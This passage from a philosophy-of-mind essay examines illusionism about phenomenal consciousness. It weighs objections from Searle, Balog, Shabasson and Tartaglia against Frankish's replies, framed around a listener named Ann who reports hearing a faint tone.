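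Evidence from different cultures could help to decide between the two views. If the judgements are hard-wired, people everywhere should be inclined to make them. If they are soft-wired, some people could hear faint tones as well as Ann does, and say so, but see nothing mysterious about hearing. In 2018, Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable, but he discussed a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, in which people were much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single category of phenomenal consciousness. That would support Balmer's view, but Chalmers thinks people may have taken "see" to mean detecting colours and "feel pain" to mean having an experience.

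The two explanations may also work together. Frankish suggests that people might combine an ability to recognise their own sensory states with a general idea of a simple inner quality, and that this idea might be innate, worked out individually or learned from others. Natural selection would then explain why Ann can tell one sound from another, while her culture might explain why she thinks hearing them has a private feel.

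### Seeming to feel

Many people immediately reject illusionism because they think an illusion is already an experience. John Searle says that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". A stick can look bent without being bent, but on his view, if it seems to Ann exactly as if she has a conscious experience, she has one.

Frankish replies that "seems" can mean two things. It can mean having an inner experience with a certain feel, in which case nobody can seem to have the feel without having it. Illusionists use it to mean that Ann represents herself as having the feel, and people can represent themselves as having things they lack. Ann may object that "It seems to me that there is a tone" is already her most cautious claim, and that she can't retreat to "It seems to seem so". Frankish agrees that nobody corrects sincere reports of this kind. But being careful about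 what is in the room doesn't make her an expert on her own mind, and he thinks her authority may be like a storyteller's over a story. Dennett's method of cataloguing how things seem to people treats her reports in much the same way.

The reply shows that Searle's objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. But the reply doesn't explain how a representation without any feel could be so convincing. The comparison with fiction is of limited help because, as Tartaglia points out in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, even thinking about Sherlock Holmes feels like something.

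Balog thinks anyone can tell by introspecting that illusionism is false. She says the view, put in the first person, is "I am aware of *q* but *q* doesn't exist", where *q* is a conscious experience. When Ann attends to her experience of the tone, her thought contains that experience, so the thought couldn't occur without it. Balog admits that a neuroscientist could describe the same situation in terms that make illusionism sound possible. But "Water isn't H2O" also sounds possible to someone who knows no chemistry, and it is false because it expresses the same proposition as "Water isn't water".

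The comparison works only if Ann's concept of her experience refers to something, as "water" does. Illusionists deny that it does. They would also reject Balog's wording and say that Ann *represents* an experience that doesn't exist, much as Macbeth represents a dagger. So the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that Ann's thought contains an experience with a feel. Frankish doubts that containing an experience would even make the thought about that experience, since putting iron filings into a thought wouldn't make it about iron.

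Balog makes a better point when she asks how people could have concepts of so many different qualities if none has ever existed. People can form the concept of a unicorn from horses and horns, but the sound of a faint tone doesn't seem to have such parts. Frankish's combined concept partly answers her question. Ann's concepts could differ because the sensory states she recognises really differ, and "this kind of quality" adds the same mistake to all of them. He still has to explain where the general idea of such a quality came from, and he admits that a theory of these concepts is hard to construct.

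### Shabasson's chamber

In *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, Shabasson (2024) argues that realism about phenomenal consciousness is incoherent. Realists usually believe in both an experience, such as pain, and the subject's awareness of what it is like. Shabasson asks whether this awareness could be mistaken and whether either the experience or the awareness could constitute consciousness by itself.

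Suppose first that awareness can be mistaken. Shabasson imagines a chamber that alters people's brains for ten minutes. On one setting, you have an excruciating experience, but it seems intensely pleasant, and you remember it as pleasant afterwards. On the other, a pleasant experience seems excruciating. Shabasson bets that you would choose the setting on which things seem pleasant. But then the experience itself makes no difference to what those ten minutes are like for you, and it has no remaining role in the theory.

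A realist might drop the separate experience and say that awareness is all there is. Shabasson replies that awareness of pain has to be about something, and nothing is left for it to be about. This reply is less convincing, because awareness of pain could be about a damaged knee, as Dretske would say. Illusionists also think that people have beliefs about experiences that don't exist, so they can't object that a state without a real object is about nothing.

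Accepting that we have experiences but denying that we are aware of them doesn't work either. Shabasson adapts an example from Frankish about two anaesthetics for a knee operation. The old one prevents pain, while the new one lets the pain occur but stops the patient from being aware of it in any way. Patients would have no reason to care which one they received.

Many realists hold that awareness of one's own experience can't be mistaken, a view that avoids these examples. If they are right, nobody could build the chamber, as Shabasson grants. He thinks their view is incoherent too, but he can't use the chamber to show this. He quotes Joseph Levine, who says that awareness seems to be a relation between a person and something else, yet finds it impossible to separate a reddish quality from awareness of it. These two observations are puzzling together, but they don't contradict each other.

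The examples work much better against the intermediary premise. If Ann had an inner tone that could change or disappear without her noticing, it wouldn't be what she cared about or what she was trying to report.

### Tartaglia's worry about evidence

Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists should be illusionists, but he thinks they then lose their evidence for physicalism. When he closes his eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch, he is inclined to judge that there is one. If nothing of the kind exists, his inclination has a cause in his nervous system but no rational basis. People relied on their experiences to work out what the physical world is like. He thinks physicalists who call experience an illusion are therefore like historians who discover that a central source for a thousand years of Egyptology was unreliable, and who then have to doubt much of what they believed about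 ancient Egypt.

The obvious reply is Frankish's distinction between having an experience and that experience having a feel. A physicist reading a thermometer only has to be right about where the mercury stands, not about whether seeing it has a private quality. Dennett compares introspection to a computer screen, where a file's icon looks nothing like anything inside the machine, but dragging it to the bin still deletes the right file.

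Tartaglia considers this distinction and says that people can reason from their experiences only because of how those experiences feel. He argues that even the shape of an apple, as we see it, would belong to the illusion. His argument assumes that scientists first study their experiences and then infer what the world is like. On the direct realist's account, scientists start with the apple and the thermometer, so they could be badly wrong about their own experiences and still be right about physics.

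His point about the red patch is harder to answer. An illusionist has to accept that Ann has no evidence for her loaded claim, although she can't help finding it convincing.

Tartaglia's solution is to keep illusionism and give up physicalism. A dreamer who looked for his experiences in the brain of his dream body would be looking in the wrong place, because his real brain is outside the dream. Tartaglia suggests that what we misrepresent as consciousness is similarly outside space and time, and that we can say nothing else about it except that it exists. If he is right, there is something real that no record could show, so Ann's observers lose the main advantage that illusionism offered them.

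### Giving up the reliability premise

Illusionists reject the reliability premise for phenomenal consciousness. That premise compares how often Ann says "yes" when she is aware of the tone with how often she says it when she isn't. In her story, being aware includes being phenomenally conscious, so illusionists think she is never aware of the tone. On their view, her hit rate is undefined and every "yes" is a false alarm. They also reject the intermediary premise, because they think there is no hidden item for her report to depend on. They can keep the observability premise, because the report is still part of the record.

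If an observer is unsure whether illusionism is true and expects the same reports either way, Ann's "yes" still makes it more probable that she is aware, just as it did when he allowed for zombies. The probability stays at zero only if he is certain that illusionism is true.

The thin claim still has an error rate. If the staff use "aware" only in the access sense, Ann's "yes" could still be right nine times in ten, but her case was never paradoxical in that sense.

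Illusionism is hard to accept for anyone who thinks Ann meant more than that, because it implies that one of the things people feel surest of is false, before anybody has explained in detail how the illusion works. It is especially hard to accept about pain. Balog imagines a brilliant creature that has no experiences and knows a great deal about human biology, but doesn't understand the badness of pain. If illusionism is true, she says, we are like that creature, only less intelligent. Frankish can answer that pain still moves people, as stories do, because people represent it as awful. That explains why a patient asks for an anaesthetic, but not why it would be wrong to refuse her one if nothing she felt was really awful.
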